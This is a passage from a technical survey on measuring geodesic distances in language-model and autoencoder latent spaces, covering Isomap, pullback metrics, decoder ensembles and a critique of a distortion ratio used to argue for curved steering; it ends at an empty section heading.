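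The distances also depend on how the vectors are prepared. For days and colours, Modell and colleagues had to project the vectors onto the first few principal components before the distances matched. The match therefore holds only for part of each vector, and they doubt that the rest is mostly noise, since many of the discarded components have clear structure. They also warn that shortcuts can cause enormous errors and that researchers often have to remove bad links by hand. Someone who knows the correct order could remove whichever links conflict with it, so researchers should choose the rule for removing links before making the comparison.

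### Controls in recent studies

Comparing Isomap with a method that uses straight-line distances shows whether the graph helps. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, defining the distance between two emotions as how well the model's activations separate them. The study scored each method on whether neighbours in its low-dimensional map were also neighbours in the original data. With one dimension, Isomap's median score was 0.161 higher in Gemma and 0.127 higher in Mistral. With more dimensions, the scores generally differed by less than 0.03, even though the study chose K to maximise Isomap's score. A flat map with two or more dimensions therefore described the emotions about as well as Isomap did.

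The same study found that graph distances in Mistral ranged from 0.80 to 1.42 times the straight-line distances for the middle 80% of pairs. These are not distortion ratios in the usual sense, because a path on a manifold cannot be shorter than the straight line between its ends. The ratios below 1 may arise because separation scores, unlike true distances, can make a route through a third emotion shorter than the direct one.

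In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compare several candidate shapes without using a graph. They specify the distances that a circle, line or set of clusters would produce, find the linear projection of the activations that best matches them, and measure the error on held-out examples. In three small models, calendar dates were best fitted by a circle when the question was who did something first and by clusters when it was about seasons, although the sentences containing the dates were the same. A distance between two dates measured with one question may therefore not apply to another.

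Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* that Isomap does not measure how strongly the data support a shape. They also ask whether a shape belongs to the concept under study or to a related one. In three language models doing two-digit arithmetic, they fitted shapes to quantities such as the last digit of the answer, then removed the directions that encode related quantities and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, removing these directions did not increase the evidence for the shape, and they classified the shape as inherited from a related concept. Some of these classifications follow from the arithmetic, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. A study using neighbourhood graphs could apply the same control by recomputing its distances after removing the directions that encode related concepts.

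Such checks matter most when an entire analysis depends on one graph. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) bases all its later analyses on shortest paths through a nearest-neighbour graph of sentence embeddings. It also removes the direction that best predicts a sentence's score on the paper's scale, but this tests where the score is encoded and doesn't check whether the graph's links are correct.

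### Concepts that suit the method

Graph distances are most credible for concepts with one or two dimensions and many closely spaced values, measured after a projection that removes most of the unrelated variation. Days of the year meet these conditions. Weekdays don't, because Gupta and colleagues found no activations in the gaps between days, so a graph path across the week adds up the distances between seven separate points and doesn't measure the length of a continuous curve. Wurgaft and colleagues avoided shortcuts by fitting smooth curves to weekdays and months instead of building a graph, but these curves cross the same gaps.

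The method is least reliable for a whole cloud of activations, whose effective dimension may be in the tens. Suppose a cloud is flat and each point has ten neighbours in random directions. The neighbour best aligned with a distant target is typically about 16 degrees off the straight line to it in two dimensions, but about 70 degrees off in 20 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, even the shortest path therefore zigzags and is longer than the straight line. A distortion ratio above 1 is thus evidence of curvature only if it also exceeds the ratio for a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance and number of points. Errors in graph distances also affect curvature estimates that take those distances as input, such as the one in Hickok and Blumberg (2023), *An Intrinsic Approach to Scalar-Curvature Estimation for Point Clouds*.

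Raval and colleagues considered using Isomap for steering but rejected it, partly because local neighbourhoods are hard to define in high dimensions without enormous amounts of data. To measure distortion ratios, they instead trained decoders and computed geodesic distances from them.

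## Geodesic distance from a learned decoder

A learned decoder can estimate geodesic distance using paths that pass between sampled points, whereas a path on a neighbourhood graph can only move from one sampled point to another. The decoder is a function f, usually a neural network, that maps d latent coordinates to a point in the activation or data space. Researchers often train it as half of an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each data point to d numbers, its code, and the decoder reconstructs the original D numbers from the code. Any values of the latent coordinates produce an output, so the outputs form a continuous d-dimensional surface near the data. The length of the shortest path along this surface is an estimate of geodesic distance. Most of the evidence about the method's reliability comes from images, not language models.

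### Why distances between codes are arbitrary

Training doesn't determine the straight-line distance between two codes, although that distance would be simpler to measure. Let f be the original decoder and h any smooth, invertible warp of the latent space. If we apply h to every code and make the decoder undo the warp first, the new decoder maps h(z) to f(h⁻¹(h(z))) = f(z). Every reconstruction stays the same, but the distances between codes can change.

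Variational autoencoders (VAEs) also push the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution, but this doesn't determine the distances between codes either. For example, rotating each code about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin preserves the Gaussian but changes some of these distances.

Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023, *Geometric Autoencoders*) trained an autoencoder to turn points on the Earth's continents into a flat map. On the map, North and South America each looked bigger than Eurasia and Africa combined. The decoder shrank the Americas again, so the reconstructed globe had the right proportions. The reconstruction error was half that of a version trained to keep areas in proportion, so a low error is no evidence that the map is faithful.

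The distances can also change when researchers retrain the same model. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on measurements of gene activity in cells. The models produced similar clusters of cells, but the distances between clusters varied significantly from one model to another.

### The pullback metric

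The solution is to measure each step in the latent space by the change it causes in the decoder's output. A small step dz changes the output by approximately J dz, where J is the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives at z. The squared length of this change is dzᵀJᵀJ dz, the same formula as for a small step on any manifold described by coordinates. The d × d matrix G = JᵀJ is called the pullback metric. *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for studying the latent spaces of generative models.

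G is a proper metric only if J has rank d, since otherwise some steps don't change the output and have length zero. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, point out that smooth, increasing activation functions and full-rank weight matrices guarantee this rank if no layer is narrower than the one before it. The same construction does not give a proper metric for an encoder, which has fewer outputs than inputs, so some steps don't change its output. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) uses an encoder on 768-dimensional word vectors and acknowledges that calling the result a pullback metric is an "abuse of language".

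As an example, take a decoder that turns a latitude a and a longitude b, both in radians, into a point on a globe of radius 1:

f(a, b) = (cos a cos b, cos a sin b, sin a).

The two columns of J are (−sin a cos b, −sin a sin b, cos a) and (−cos a sin b, cos a cos b, 0). They are perpendicular and have squared lengths 1 and cos² a, so G is diagonal with these entries. A step of 0.1 in longitude therefore has length 0.1 at the equator but 0.05 at 60° north, where cos a is ½.

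We can warp the latent space by replacing the latitude a with s = sin a. Latitudes of 0°, 30° and 60° become 0, 0.5 and 0.866, so two gaps that were equal are now 0.5 and 0.366. The matching decoder is (√(1 − s²) cos b, √(1 − s²) sin b, s), and its metric has 1/(1 − s²) and 1 − s² on the diagonal. Adding up the small steps ds/√(1 − s²) gives 0.524 for both gaps, the same as before the warp, because the change in the metric cancels the warp.

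### Finding the shortest path

A path γ(t) through the latent space, with t running from 0 to 1 and velocity γ′, has length L and energy E:

L = ∫ √(γ′ᵀ G γ′) dt,  E = ½ ∫ γ′ᵀ G γ′ dt.

The length L of a path depends only on its route, but the energy E also depends on how the speed varies along it. L² is never more than 2E, and the two are equal when the speed is constant. Minimising the energy therefore gives a shortest path with constant speed, so when a computer approximates the path by a finite chain of points, they stay evenly spaced.

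For a chain of T steps through codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T, the energy is approximately

E ≈ (T/2) Σ ‖f(zᵢ₊₁) − f(zᵢ)‖².

Shao and colleagues minimise it as follows.

1. Space the codes evenly along the straight line between the two end codes.
2. For each code between the ends, compute f(zᵢ₊₁) − 2f(zᵢ) + f(zᵢ₋₁). This vector points from the decoded point towards the midpoint of its two neighbours.
3. Multiply the vector by Jᵀ, which discards the part that points off the surface and converts the rest to a latent direction. Move zᵢ a small distance in that direction.
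4. Repeat until the codes stop moving, then add up the distances between successive decoded points.

The procedure needs only first derivatives of the decoder. Syrota and colleagues instead represent the path as the straight line plus a cubic spline that is zero at both ends, and adjust the spline to minimise the energy.

Two points on the globe at 60° north, with longitudes 90° apart, have codes that are 1.571 apart. The straight latent path between them follows the line of latitude and has a decoded length of 0.785. With a single code halfway along this path, the energy is 0.293. The algorithm moves that code north to a latitude of 67.8°, where the energy is 0.258. With more codes, the chain approaches the great-circle arc between the two points, which has a length of 0.723. The straight line through the globe measures 0.707.

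Gradient descent finds a path that no small adjustment can shorten, but this can be the long way round a loop. Using too few steps can also produce a shortcut, like a false link in a neighbourhood graph, because the algorithm measures each step in a straight line through the surrounding space. Suppose two points are L apart along the surface and h apart in a straight line. A chain of T evenly spaced steps along the surface has energy of about L²/2, while a chain that stays at one end and then jumps to the other in one step has energy Th²/2. The jump has lower energy when T is less than about (L/h)². For two points on neighbouring turns of a rolled sheet with L = 10h, the chain needs more than about 100 steps to make the path along the surface the lower-energy one.

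Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, tested whether decoder-based distances are more useful than straight-line distances between codes. They trained VAEs on three sets of handwritten digits, each containing three digit classes, and used each kind of distance to sort the codes into clusters. The clusters matched the true digits with scores of 78, 78 and 65% for straight-line distances, and 94, 90 and 81% for decoder-based distances. Their metric also lengthened paths through regions where the variance of the decoder's output changed rapidly, so JᵀJ may not account for the whole improvement.

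### Distances that survive retraining

Syrota and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, retraining cannot change the geodesic distance between two data points. Their theorem concerns two models that fit the data with exactly the same probability distribution. It assumes that the latent space is closed and bounded, and that the smooth decoders f_a and f_b have three properties:

- **Injective.** A decoder never maps two different codes to the same output.
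- **Full rank.** J has rank d everywhere, so every small step changes the output.
- **Shared image.** Both decoders can produce exactly the same set of outputs.

The proof matches up the codes of the two models. Because the decoders are injective and share an image, each code z in the first model corresponds to exactly one code A(z) in the second, the one with the same output. Since f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z), the chain rule gives J_b J_A = J_a, where J_A is the matrix of partial derivatives of A. It follows that

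J_Aᵀ G_b J_A = J_Aᵀ J_bᵀ J_b J_A = J_aᵀ J_a = G_a.

Every small step therefore has the same length in both models, and so does every path. Angles, areas and intrinsic curvature also agree. Syrota and colleagues show that straight-line distances between codes can be guaranteed to agree between models only if the decoder's surface is intrinsically flat.

Two networks trained on finite data will rarely have exactly the same image, so Syrota and colleagues also tested the claim in practice. They trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. The first test used three classes of handwritten digits, two latent coordinates and a decoder that was injective by design. The second used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs,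 with 64 latent coordinates and an ordinary VAE. Its decoder need not be injective, but they checked that its J had full rank.

Geodesic distances varied less in both tests, with t-statistics of −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces. The paper lists both p-values as 1.00 because its null hypothesis is that geodesic distances vary less. Under the usual null hypothesis, that they do not vary less, both p-values would be far below 0.001.

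The t-statistics probably overstate the evidence, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and so are not independent. Syrota and colleagues also computed geodesics with an ensemble of eight decoders, and averaging over decoders may have reduced the variation. A model that doubled every distance between codes would also count as unstable on their measure, even though the relative distances would be unchanged. Rescaling each model's distances to the same average would remove this effect.

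For the faces, the images along the geodesic looked almost the same as those along the straight latent path. Shao and colleagues had also found that the two paths nearly coincide in VAEs trained on faces and house numbers. In such models, the greater stability comes mainly from measuring the path's length in the output space, not from finding a better path. Measuring the length of the decoded straight path should therefore give a similar distance without optimisation.

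### Stable distances can be wrong

A distance can be perfectly stable when the model is retrained and still carry no information about the manifold. The straight-line distance between two images' pixels doesn't depend on any model, so it would score better than both of the distances in the test. Syrota and colleagues give a simpler example, a distance that is 0 between identical points and 1 between all others. Retraining can reveal errors that depend on the random start, but not errors that every model shares.

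One source of shared error is the way we measure distance in the output space. JᵀJ weights every output coordinate equally. A different output metric M gives JᵀMJ, which can change the shortest paths. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that a pullback metric inherits the faults of the output metric, such as the poor match between pixel differences and what people see. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) notes that the result also depends on which output space researchers choose and whether they trained the decoder to reconstruct its inputs or to classify them.

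Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, which make it easier to choose a metric. Activations have no such units. Park and colleagues showed that, for the last layer, an invertible transformation can change all the lengths without changing the model's output probabilities. A metric based on the output probabilities, such as the Fisher or Hellinger metric, avoids this problem but measures something different from distance in activation space.

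### The number of latent coordinates

The choice of d can matter even more. In *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) examined the extreme case where the latent space has as many dimensions as the data. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The deterministic version of this process is a bijective decoder, because it pairs each noise vector with exactly one image of the same dimension, and each image with exactly one noise vector.

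Karczewski and colleagues prove that every pullback geodesic of such a decoder decodes to a straight line in the data space. The pullback length of a latent path is the ordinary length of its decoded path, which cannot be shorter than the straight line between its ends. Since the decoder can produce every point on that line, some latent path decodes to it, and that path is the shortest. For two photographs, the geodesic decodes to a cross-fade from one to the other. The distortion ratio is exactly 1, no matter how curved the data is.

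Syrota and colleagues list diffusion models among the models that satisfy their assumptions. Geodesic distances in a diffusion model are therefore stable under retraining, but they are just straight-line distances between images.

The distance depends on the number of coordinates, d. On a circle of radius 1, a decoder with one coordinate, the angle, gives a distance of 3.14 between opposite points. A bijective decoder with two coordinates gives a distance of 2, because it covers the whole plane, including the inside of the circle. Too few coordinates can make distances too long. If a decoder with one coordinate has to cover a unit square, its curve must run back and forth across the square. With passes 0.1 apart, two points 0.1 apart on the same edge can be 2.1 apart along the curve.

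Karczewski and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, the pullback metric is informative only if the latent dimension d matches the data's intrinsic dimension. But estimates of intrinsic dimension can be far off when the true value is high, so they aren't a reliable way to choose d. A decoder with somewhat too many latent coordinates gives paths more ways to cross regions without data, though it doesn't necessarily reduce geodesics to straight lines. Decoder ensembles can discourage such paths by increasing their measured length in these regions. Researchers can also repeat the measurement with several values of d. If the distortion ratio falls steadily towards 1 as d grows, its value at any one d is weak evidence about the manifold.

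### Keeping paths on a learned manifold

In *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025) allow the latent space to have more dimensions than are needed to represent the data. They assume the codes lie near a lower-dimensional manifold in it, learn where that manifold is, and keep the path close to it.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the codes, and train a second network, Π, to recover the original codes. The ideal Π returns a weighted average of the codes near its input, which pulls stray points back towards the manifold.
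2. Use the difference z − Π(z) as a test of whether z is on the manifold. It is close to zero there and usually grows as z moves away.
3. Minimise the energy of a chain of codes while penalising every code for which this difference is large.

The length of each step can be the distance between the codes or, as with the pullback metric, the distance between the decoded points. The penalty keeps the path near the codes of real data, so extra latent coordinates no longer create shortcuts. The method doesn't need the manifold's dimension in advance, but it needs a value for σ. A large σ smooths out noise but also distorts the manifold. If the codes cover a circle of radius 1 evenly, the ideal Π moves points on the circle inwards by about 0.001 when σ is 0.05 and by 0.14 when σ is 0.5.

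Hartwig and colleagues tested their optimiser on a torus against an existing one that uses two coordinates for the surface. The two paths had energies of 4.7889 and 4.7892. Both optimisers used the exact formula for the torus, so this comparison tests only the optimisation. In a separate test, paths computed with a learned Π closely followed the exact geodesic.

They also applied the method to about 52,000 frames of one person's movements, compressed by an autoencoder to ten latent coordinates. Straight latent paths between two poses produced contracted shoulders and hips, and limbs that passed through each other. The constrained paths produced realistic poses. This supports using the method to interpolate between poses, but realistic poses don't guarantee that the path's length is accurate.

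Hartwig and colleagues tested at most 84 latent dimensions and don't provide a full error analysis. Activations with 4,096 coordinates would probably need to be compressed first, which could discard part of their geometry. The method also needs codes that cover the manifold without large gaps. If the codes form separate clusters, as the weekday activations appear to, no continuous path between two clusters can stay near the data, so the geodesic distance between them is undefined.

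## Using disagreement between decoders to mark missing data

The shortest path between two latent codes can run through a region where the encoder placed no data, and its length then depends on how the decoder happened to fill the gap. One remedy is to treat the decoder as uncertain there and count uncertain steps as longer. Disagreement between several decoders trained on the same data is a practical measure of this uncertainty, because the decoders should differ mainly where no data constrain them.

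### How smooth decoders create shortcuts

Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, argues that a single decoder cannot recover a manifold's geometry even from unlimited, noise-free data. With enough data, the decoder's pullback metric becomes correct on the manifold. But if the manifold is a circle, for example, more data still leave the hole in the middle empty, and the metric there depends on the fitting method. Most methods favour smooth functions, whose derivatives stay small unless fitting the data requires large ones, so steps through a gap are short under the metric.

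Hauberg works out two cases for kernel regression, which predicts each output as a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the data. In the first, the bumps fade far from the data and the prediction settles to a constant. Its derivatives are then zero, so a path there has zero measured length however far it goes. Hauberg calls these regions "teleports". In the second, an added linear term makes the regression extrapolate to a flat plane, and the shortest paths run almost straight across the gap in the data.

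He illustrated this with a loop in 1,000 dimensions. For each of 200 random angles t, he set a point's first three coordinates to (cos t, sin t, cos t sin t) and the other 997 to zero, then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every coordinate. He used the first two coordinates of each point as its latent code, so the codes formed a noisy circle and the correct paths between them were circular arcs. With an ordinary neural network decoder, the paths were nearly straight lines.

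Shao and colleagues found that geodesics in their image models nearly coincide with straight latent paths. They concluded that the manifolds have surprisingly little curvature, though they had tested only one type of network on two datasets. Hauberg replies that the flatness is most likely an artefact, because Shao and colleagues used only the decoder's average output and ignored its uncertainty. Straight paths from a single decoder can't show that the manifold is flat, since a decoder that smoothly fills a gap in the data also produces them.

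To keep paths on the data, the metric has to be large where there is no data. According to Hauberg, it is large enough if a latent step of length 1 in those regions has length at least r under the metric, where r is the largest distance between two points along the manifold. A single decoder could meet this condition only by being steep where it has no data, which would make the fit unstable.

### The expected metric

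A probabilistic decoder can make such steps expensive without steep slopes in its average output. Treat the matrix J of the decoder's partial derivatives as random, with mean E[J] and deviation Δ = J − E[J]. The average of the pullback metric is then

E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + E[ΔᵀΔ],

because the cross terms average to zero. The last term is the covariance of J, summed over the output coordinates. For a latent step dz, it adds the average of ‖Δ dz‖², which is never negative, so uncertainty about the decoder's slope can only lengthen a step.

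Suppose a decoder fills the hole inside a circle of radius 1 with a flat disc, and uncertainty raises the expected squared length of a unit step there from 1 to 1 + v. The straight path between opposite points on the circle then has length 2√(1 + v), while the path around the circle has length 3.14. At v = 0.5, the shortest path still crosses the hole and has length 2.45. Once v exceeds 1.47, the shortest path follows the circle, and raising v further does not change the distance.

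Hauberg used a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to all the functions that could have produced the data. Its covariance term falls to zero near dense data and rises to a fixed level away from them. On the loop, the resulting paths were roughly circular arcs. The table gives the correlation between the lengths of the estimated paths and the correct arcs, and the average Hausdorff distance between them. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other.

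| Decoder | Correlation of lengths | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| VAE with radial-basis variance | 0.983 | 0.79 |
| VAE with ordinary variance network | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| Two kernel regressions without uncertainty | 0.843 and 0.893 | 5.44 and 3.47 |

The correlations are nearly the same across the autoencoders, although their paths differ greatly. Correlation is a weak test here because a method that always cuts across the hole would still score well. On a perfect circle, the straight-line distances between random pairs of points have a correlation of 0.98 with the distances along the arc. Hauberg also measured both lengths with each model's own metric, so the correlation can't reveal an error in the metric.

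Geodesics of the expected metric minimise the average energy of a path, but not necessarily its average length. Hauberg shows that they can be longer on average if their length varies less. The difference matters less in high dimensions, because the variance of the metric, scaled by the number of output coordinates D, shrinks in proportion to 1/D.

### Variance networks built by hand

Gaussian processes are not the usual choice for large decoders, so Arvanitidis and colleagues had looked for uncertainty in the VAE itself. A VAE's decoder has two outputs, a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z), and it models a data point as μ(z) + σ(z)ε, where ε is random noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. Differentiating this and averaging over the noise gives

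E[JᵀJ] = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ hold the partial derivatives of μ and σ. The second term depends on how fast σ changes, not on how large it is. Many public VAE implementations fix σ at a constant, which makes the term zero.

Training σ alone doesn't solve the problem, because an ordinary network interpolates σ smoothly between regions with data. A gap between two well-sampled regions therefore also gets a small σ. Hauberg compares this to inferring a precise temperature at the equator from precise readings at the two poles.

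Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore modelled the precision, 1/σ², with a radial-basis network, which is a sum of bumps centred on clusters of codes, plus a tiny constant. Precision falls with distance from the clusters, so σ rises as a path enters a gap and falls as it leaves. How high σ rises depends on the width of the bumps and on the constant. The researcher sets a multiplier for the width by hand, so the length of a path through a gap is partly a modelling choice.

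The method worked on Hauberg's loop, but he considers it a heuristic that fits the variance imperfectly. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to decoders that output other kinds of probability distribution, but it still required a decoder designed to become uncertain away from the data.

### One encoder, several decoders

In *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024) report that such heuristics tend to fail beyond a handful of latent dimensions. They propose instead an ensemble of one encoder and several decoders with different random initializations. Each batch of training data updates the encoder and one randomly chosen decoder. In a two-dimensional latent space for three classes of handwritten digits, disagreement between the decoders generally grew with distance from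 the digits' codes.

Syrota and colleagues averaged the decoders' pullback metrics, which means minimising the average energy of a path over the ensemble. The resulting paths followed the data less closely than the researchers had hoped. They suspect that the ensemble understates uncertainty because every decoder trains on the same points.

The plain average also doesn't capture a constant offset between decoders, although it reflects disagreement about slopes. Suppose one decoder outputs 1.0 and 1.1 for two neighbouring codes in a gap, and another outputs 3.0 and 3.1. Their outputs differ by 2 at each code, but each decoder's output changes by only 0.1 between the codes, so the average squared step is 0.01.

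The solution of Syrota and colleagues was to draw a decoder at random for each end of a step, independently of the other end. In the example, the four possible pairings give squared differences of 0.01, 0.01, 4.41 and 3.61, with an average of 2.01. In general, if x₁ and x₂ are the outputs at the two ends of a step, the average squared difference is

‖E[x₂] − E[x₁]‖² + tr Σ₁₁ + tr Σ₂₂,

where tr Σ₁₁ and tr Σ₂₂ are the total variances of the two outputs across decoders. The plain version also subtracts 2 tr Σ₁₂, twice the total covariance between the outputs, and this cancels most of the disagreement when the decoders move in parallel.

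Syrota and colleagues defend dropping this covariance partly because, in a Gaussian process, it shrinks as two codes move apart. But for very short steps the covariance is not negligible, and dropping it changes what the energy measures. If the total variance V is constant along a path, T short steps contribute about 2TV to the sum of squared differences, while movement along a decoded path of length L contributes about L²/T. Doubling the number of steps therefore quadruples the weight of disagreement relative to movement. As the steps get finer, the paired energy does not converge to the energy of a fixed metric, and it is positive even for a path that stays still. The paired energy can help find a path near the data, but the length of that path should then be measured with one decoder at a time.

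### Repeatability after retraining

Syrota and colleagues compared the ensemble with the radial-basis method. As in their later work on retraining, they used 30 random seeds and 100 pairs of test images, and measured how much each distance varied relative to its average. They used two latent dimensions for images of digits and clothing, and repeated the digit test with 50 dimensions.

As in the later study, the null hypothesis was the hoped-for result, in this case that the ensemble's distances vary less than the radial-basis distances. The p-values of 0.999 or higher therefore mean only that the tests failed to reject it. The evidence for the ensemble comes from the t-statistics, which were −16.8 for three digit classes, −16.3 for all ten, −15.3 for clothing and −6.5 for ten digit classes in 50 dimensions. All four would be highly significant under the usual null hypothesis.

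The advantage was less consistent in the larger latent space. For the ten digit classes, the average difference between the methods fell from about 1.6 times its standard deviation across pairs to about 0.65 times. The pairs are again not independent, so the t-statistics overstate the evidence. The radial-basis method may be unstable partly because it has only ten bumps, whose positions could change between runs.

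The test concerns repeatability, not accuracy, and the digit and clothing images have no known geodesics to compare with.

### How much disagreement is enough

Decoders with the same architecture and training data may extrapolate similarly and so agree in gaps in the training data, which makes paths through those gaps too short. Decoders can also disagree where data exist, for example if noise or incomplete training leaves them with different fits, and paths along the manifold are then too long.

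The size of the disagreement matters most when the data form separate clusters. Too large a penalty does no harm on a complete circle, because the path can follow the data around it, but any path between two clusters has to cross the gap. If the clusters are 1 apart in a straight line and uncertainty raises the expected squared length of each unit step between them to 1 + v, the distance is √(1 + v), which is 2 at v = 3 and 4 at v = 15. The distortion ratio is then 2 or 4, even though the data contain no curve. It measures how much the decoders disagree about the gap, which could change with a different architecture or number of training steps.

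High-dimensional latent spaces have a related problem even without clusters. VAE training pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has no holes. With 10,000 codes in two dimensions, the midpoint between two random codes typically has another code within 0.02 of it. In 50 dimensions, if all the coordinates are in use, two random codes are about 10 apart. Their midpoint is about 5 from each, and few or no other codes are closer to it, so almost the whole path between the two lies far from any code. If the decoders disagree there, the path becomes longer even when the data are flat.

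Hartwig and colleagues constrain paths to stay close to the codes, so they don't have to choose how heavily to penalize uncertainty. However, their method leaves the distance between separate clusters undefined.

### Decoders must share latent coordinates

Averaging metrics at a latent point z makes sense only if z represents the same data in every decoder. A shared encoder ensures this wherever there are data, because every decoder has to reconstruct the same points from the same codes. Separately trained autoencoders do not guarantee this, because retraining can warp the latent space.

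Averaging across such a warp can distort distances even when every model is perfect. Suppose the data lie along a straight line of length 1. One decoder maps the code z to position z, and another maps it to position z². Each gives exact distances when used with its own encoder. Their metrics are 1 and 4z², which average to (1 + 4z²)/2. With the first model's codes, this average gives a length of 0.18 for the first quarter of the line and 0.36 for the last quarter, although both are 0.25. More data or more accurate decoders would not correct this. Pairing different decoders adds another error, because their outputs at the same z differ even where both models have low uncertainty.

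In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) separates these two sources of variation in ensembles of image classifiers. Building on *It's All Relative* (Mager, Maiorca and Hansen, 2024), Maiorca treats the variance of a latent vector as the sum of model uncertainty and reparameterisation noise, which comes only from differences in coordinates. To reduce the noise, Maiorca describes each vector by its cosine similarities to the same network's latent vectors for a fixed set of reference inputs. Rotating or rescaling the latent space leaves these similarities unchanged.

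Maiorca and colleagues trained three copies of each of two classifiers, then sampled 21 networks along a curve of nearly constant loss between each pair of copies. They computed the share of the total variance that came from differences between images rather than between networks. This share was higher with the similarity-based coordinates in almost every comparison, so differences in coordinates had caused much of the apparent disagreement. But cosine similarity worked best for one architecture and Euclidean distance for the other. Cosine similarity also inflates the uncertainty of vectors close to zero, so the correction can introduce its own bias.

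These experiments used classifiers and did not measure geodesics. Retrained autoencoders can also differ by warps more general than rotation and rescaling, and cosine similarity would not remove those warps. For decoder ensembles, a shared encoder is the simpler solution. Researchers who already have separate autoencoders can instead encode the same two data points in each model, compute the distance between them within each model, and average the distances. This avoids mixing coordinates but loses the penalty for disagreement. Raval and colleagues trained whole autoencoders independently on language-model activations and averaged their metrics at the same latent points, but they describe no step for aligning the coordinates.

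### Tests against known distances

Hauberg's loop has an intrinsic dimension of 1 in a 1,000-dimensional ambient space. He supplied the latent codes instead of learning them, and he did not test a decoder ensemble. Syrota and colleagues did test ensembles, but on 784-pixel images whose true geodesics are unknown. Neither study shows that an ensemble gives accurate distances for activations with 4,096 coordinates and an effective dimension in the tens.

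A direct test would place a surface with known geodesics in a 4,096-dimensional space, add realistic noise, remove part of the surface, and train the ensemble on what remains. The estimated lengths should match the true ones and stay the same when the number of decoders or path steps changes. Training the same ensemble on a Gaussian cloud with the covariance of the real activations would show how much longer the decoders' disagreement makes paths when the data has neither curvature nor a hole.

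## Comparing geodesic with straight-line distance in language models

Raval and colleagues used a set of decoders to argue that the activation spaces of language models are curved and that steering should follow the curves. Their argument has four steps:

1. The geodesic distance between two activations is much larger than the straight-line distance, so the activation space is curved.
2. In a curved space, no single direction represents a concept everywhere, so the linear representation hypothesis fails.
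3. Steering along a straight line therefore pushes activations off the manifold, where the model behaves unreliably.
4. Steering along a curve should keep activations closer to the data and work better.

### The distortion ratio

Raval and colleagues studied eight concepts in layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and layer 22 of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. Four concepts involve a choice between two answers: whether the model seeks power, seeks wealth, accepts correction by its operators or correctly describes itself as an AI. The other four are tones of writing, namely humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness. For each concept, a language model generated roughly 5,700 to 9,800 labelled examples, half showing the trait strongly and half showing almost none of it.

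They trained several VAEs on the activations for each concept, averaged the decoders' pullback metrics, and found geodesics by minimising the energy of a chain of latent codes. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, with codes z₁ and z₂, they computed the distortion ratio

ρ = d_geo(z₁, z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

They interpret a ratio near 1 as flat geometry and a much larger one as strong distortion. The average ratios were well above 1 and differed between concepts.

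### A flat plane with a ratio of 5

This fraction divides a length in activation space by a distance between latent codes. Suppose the activations fill a flat plane and the decoder is x = 5z. The pullback metric is then 25 times the identity matrix, so every latent step is five times as long in activation space, and the ratio is 5 for every pair of points. With the decoder x = 0.2z, the ratio is 0.2, even though a geodesic can't be shorter than the straight line between its endpoints.

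VAE training tends to produce such stretching, because it pulls the codes towards variance 1 in each coordinate and the decoder has to restore the scale of the activations. Suppose the decoder is linear, the activations form a Gaussian cloud, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error plus β times the penalty on the codes. The best decoder then stretches each latent coordinate it uses by exactly √(λ − β/2), where λ is the variance of the activations along the matching principal component. With β = 1 and a standard deviation of 5 along that component, the stretch is about 4.95.

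On a flat cloud, the ratio therefore mostly measures how widely the activations spread, so differences between concepts could just be differences in spread. Rescaling each activation coordinate to variance 1 before training wouldn't solve this, because correlated coordinates still produce principal components with large variance. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 coordinates, so a component with 5% of the total variance would have λ ≈ 102 and a stretch of about 10.

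Dividing by the straight-line distance between the decoded points, ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, removes the problem and gives exactly 1 for both linear decoders above. With several decoders, the denominator can be the root mean square of their straight-line distances. The ratio is then never below 1, and it equals 1 when every decoder is linear. Raval and colleagues use the uncorrected ratio in a summary of the study for Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy. They add that they have not yet released the code and datasets, which other researchers would need to recompute the ratio.

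### Unaligned decoders and separate classes

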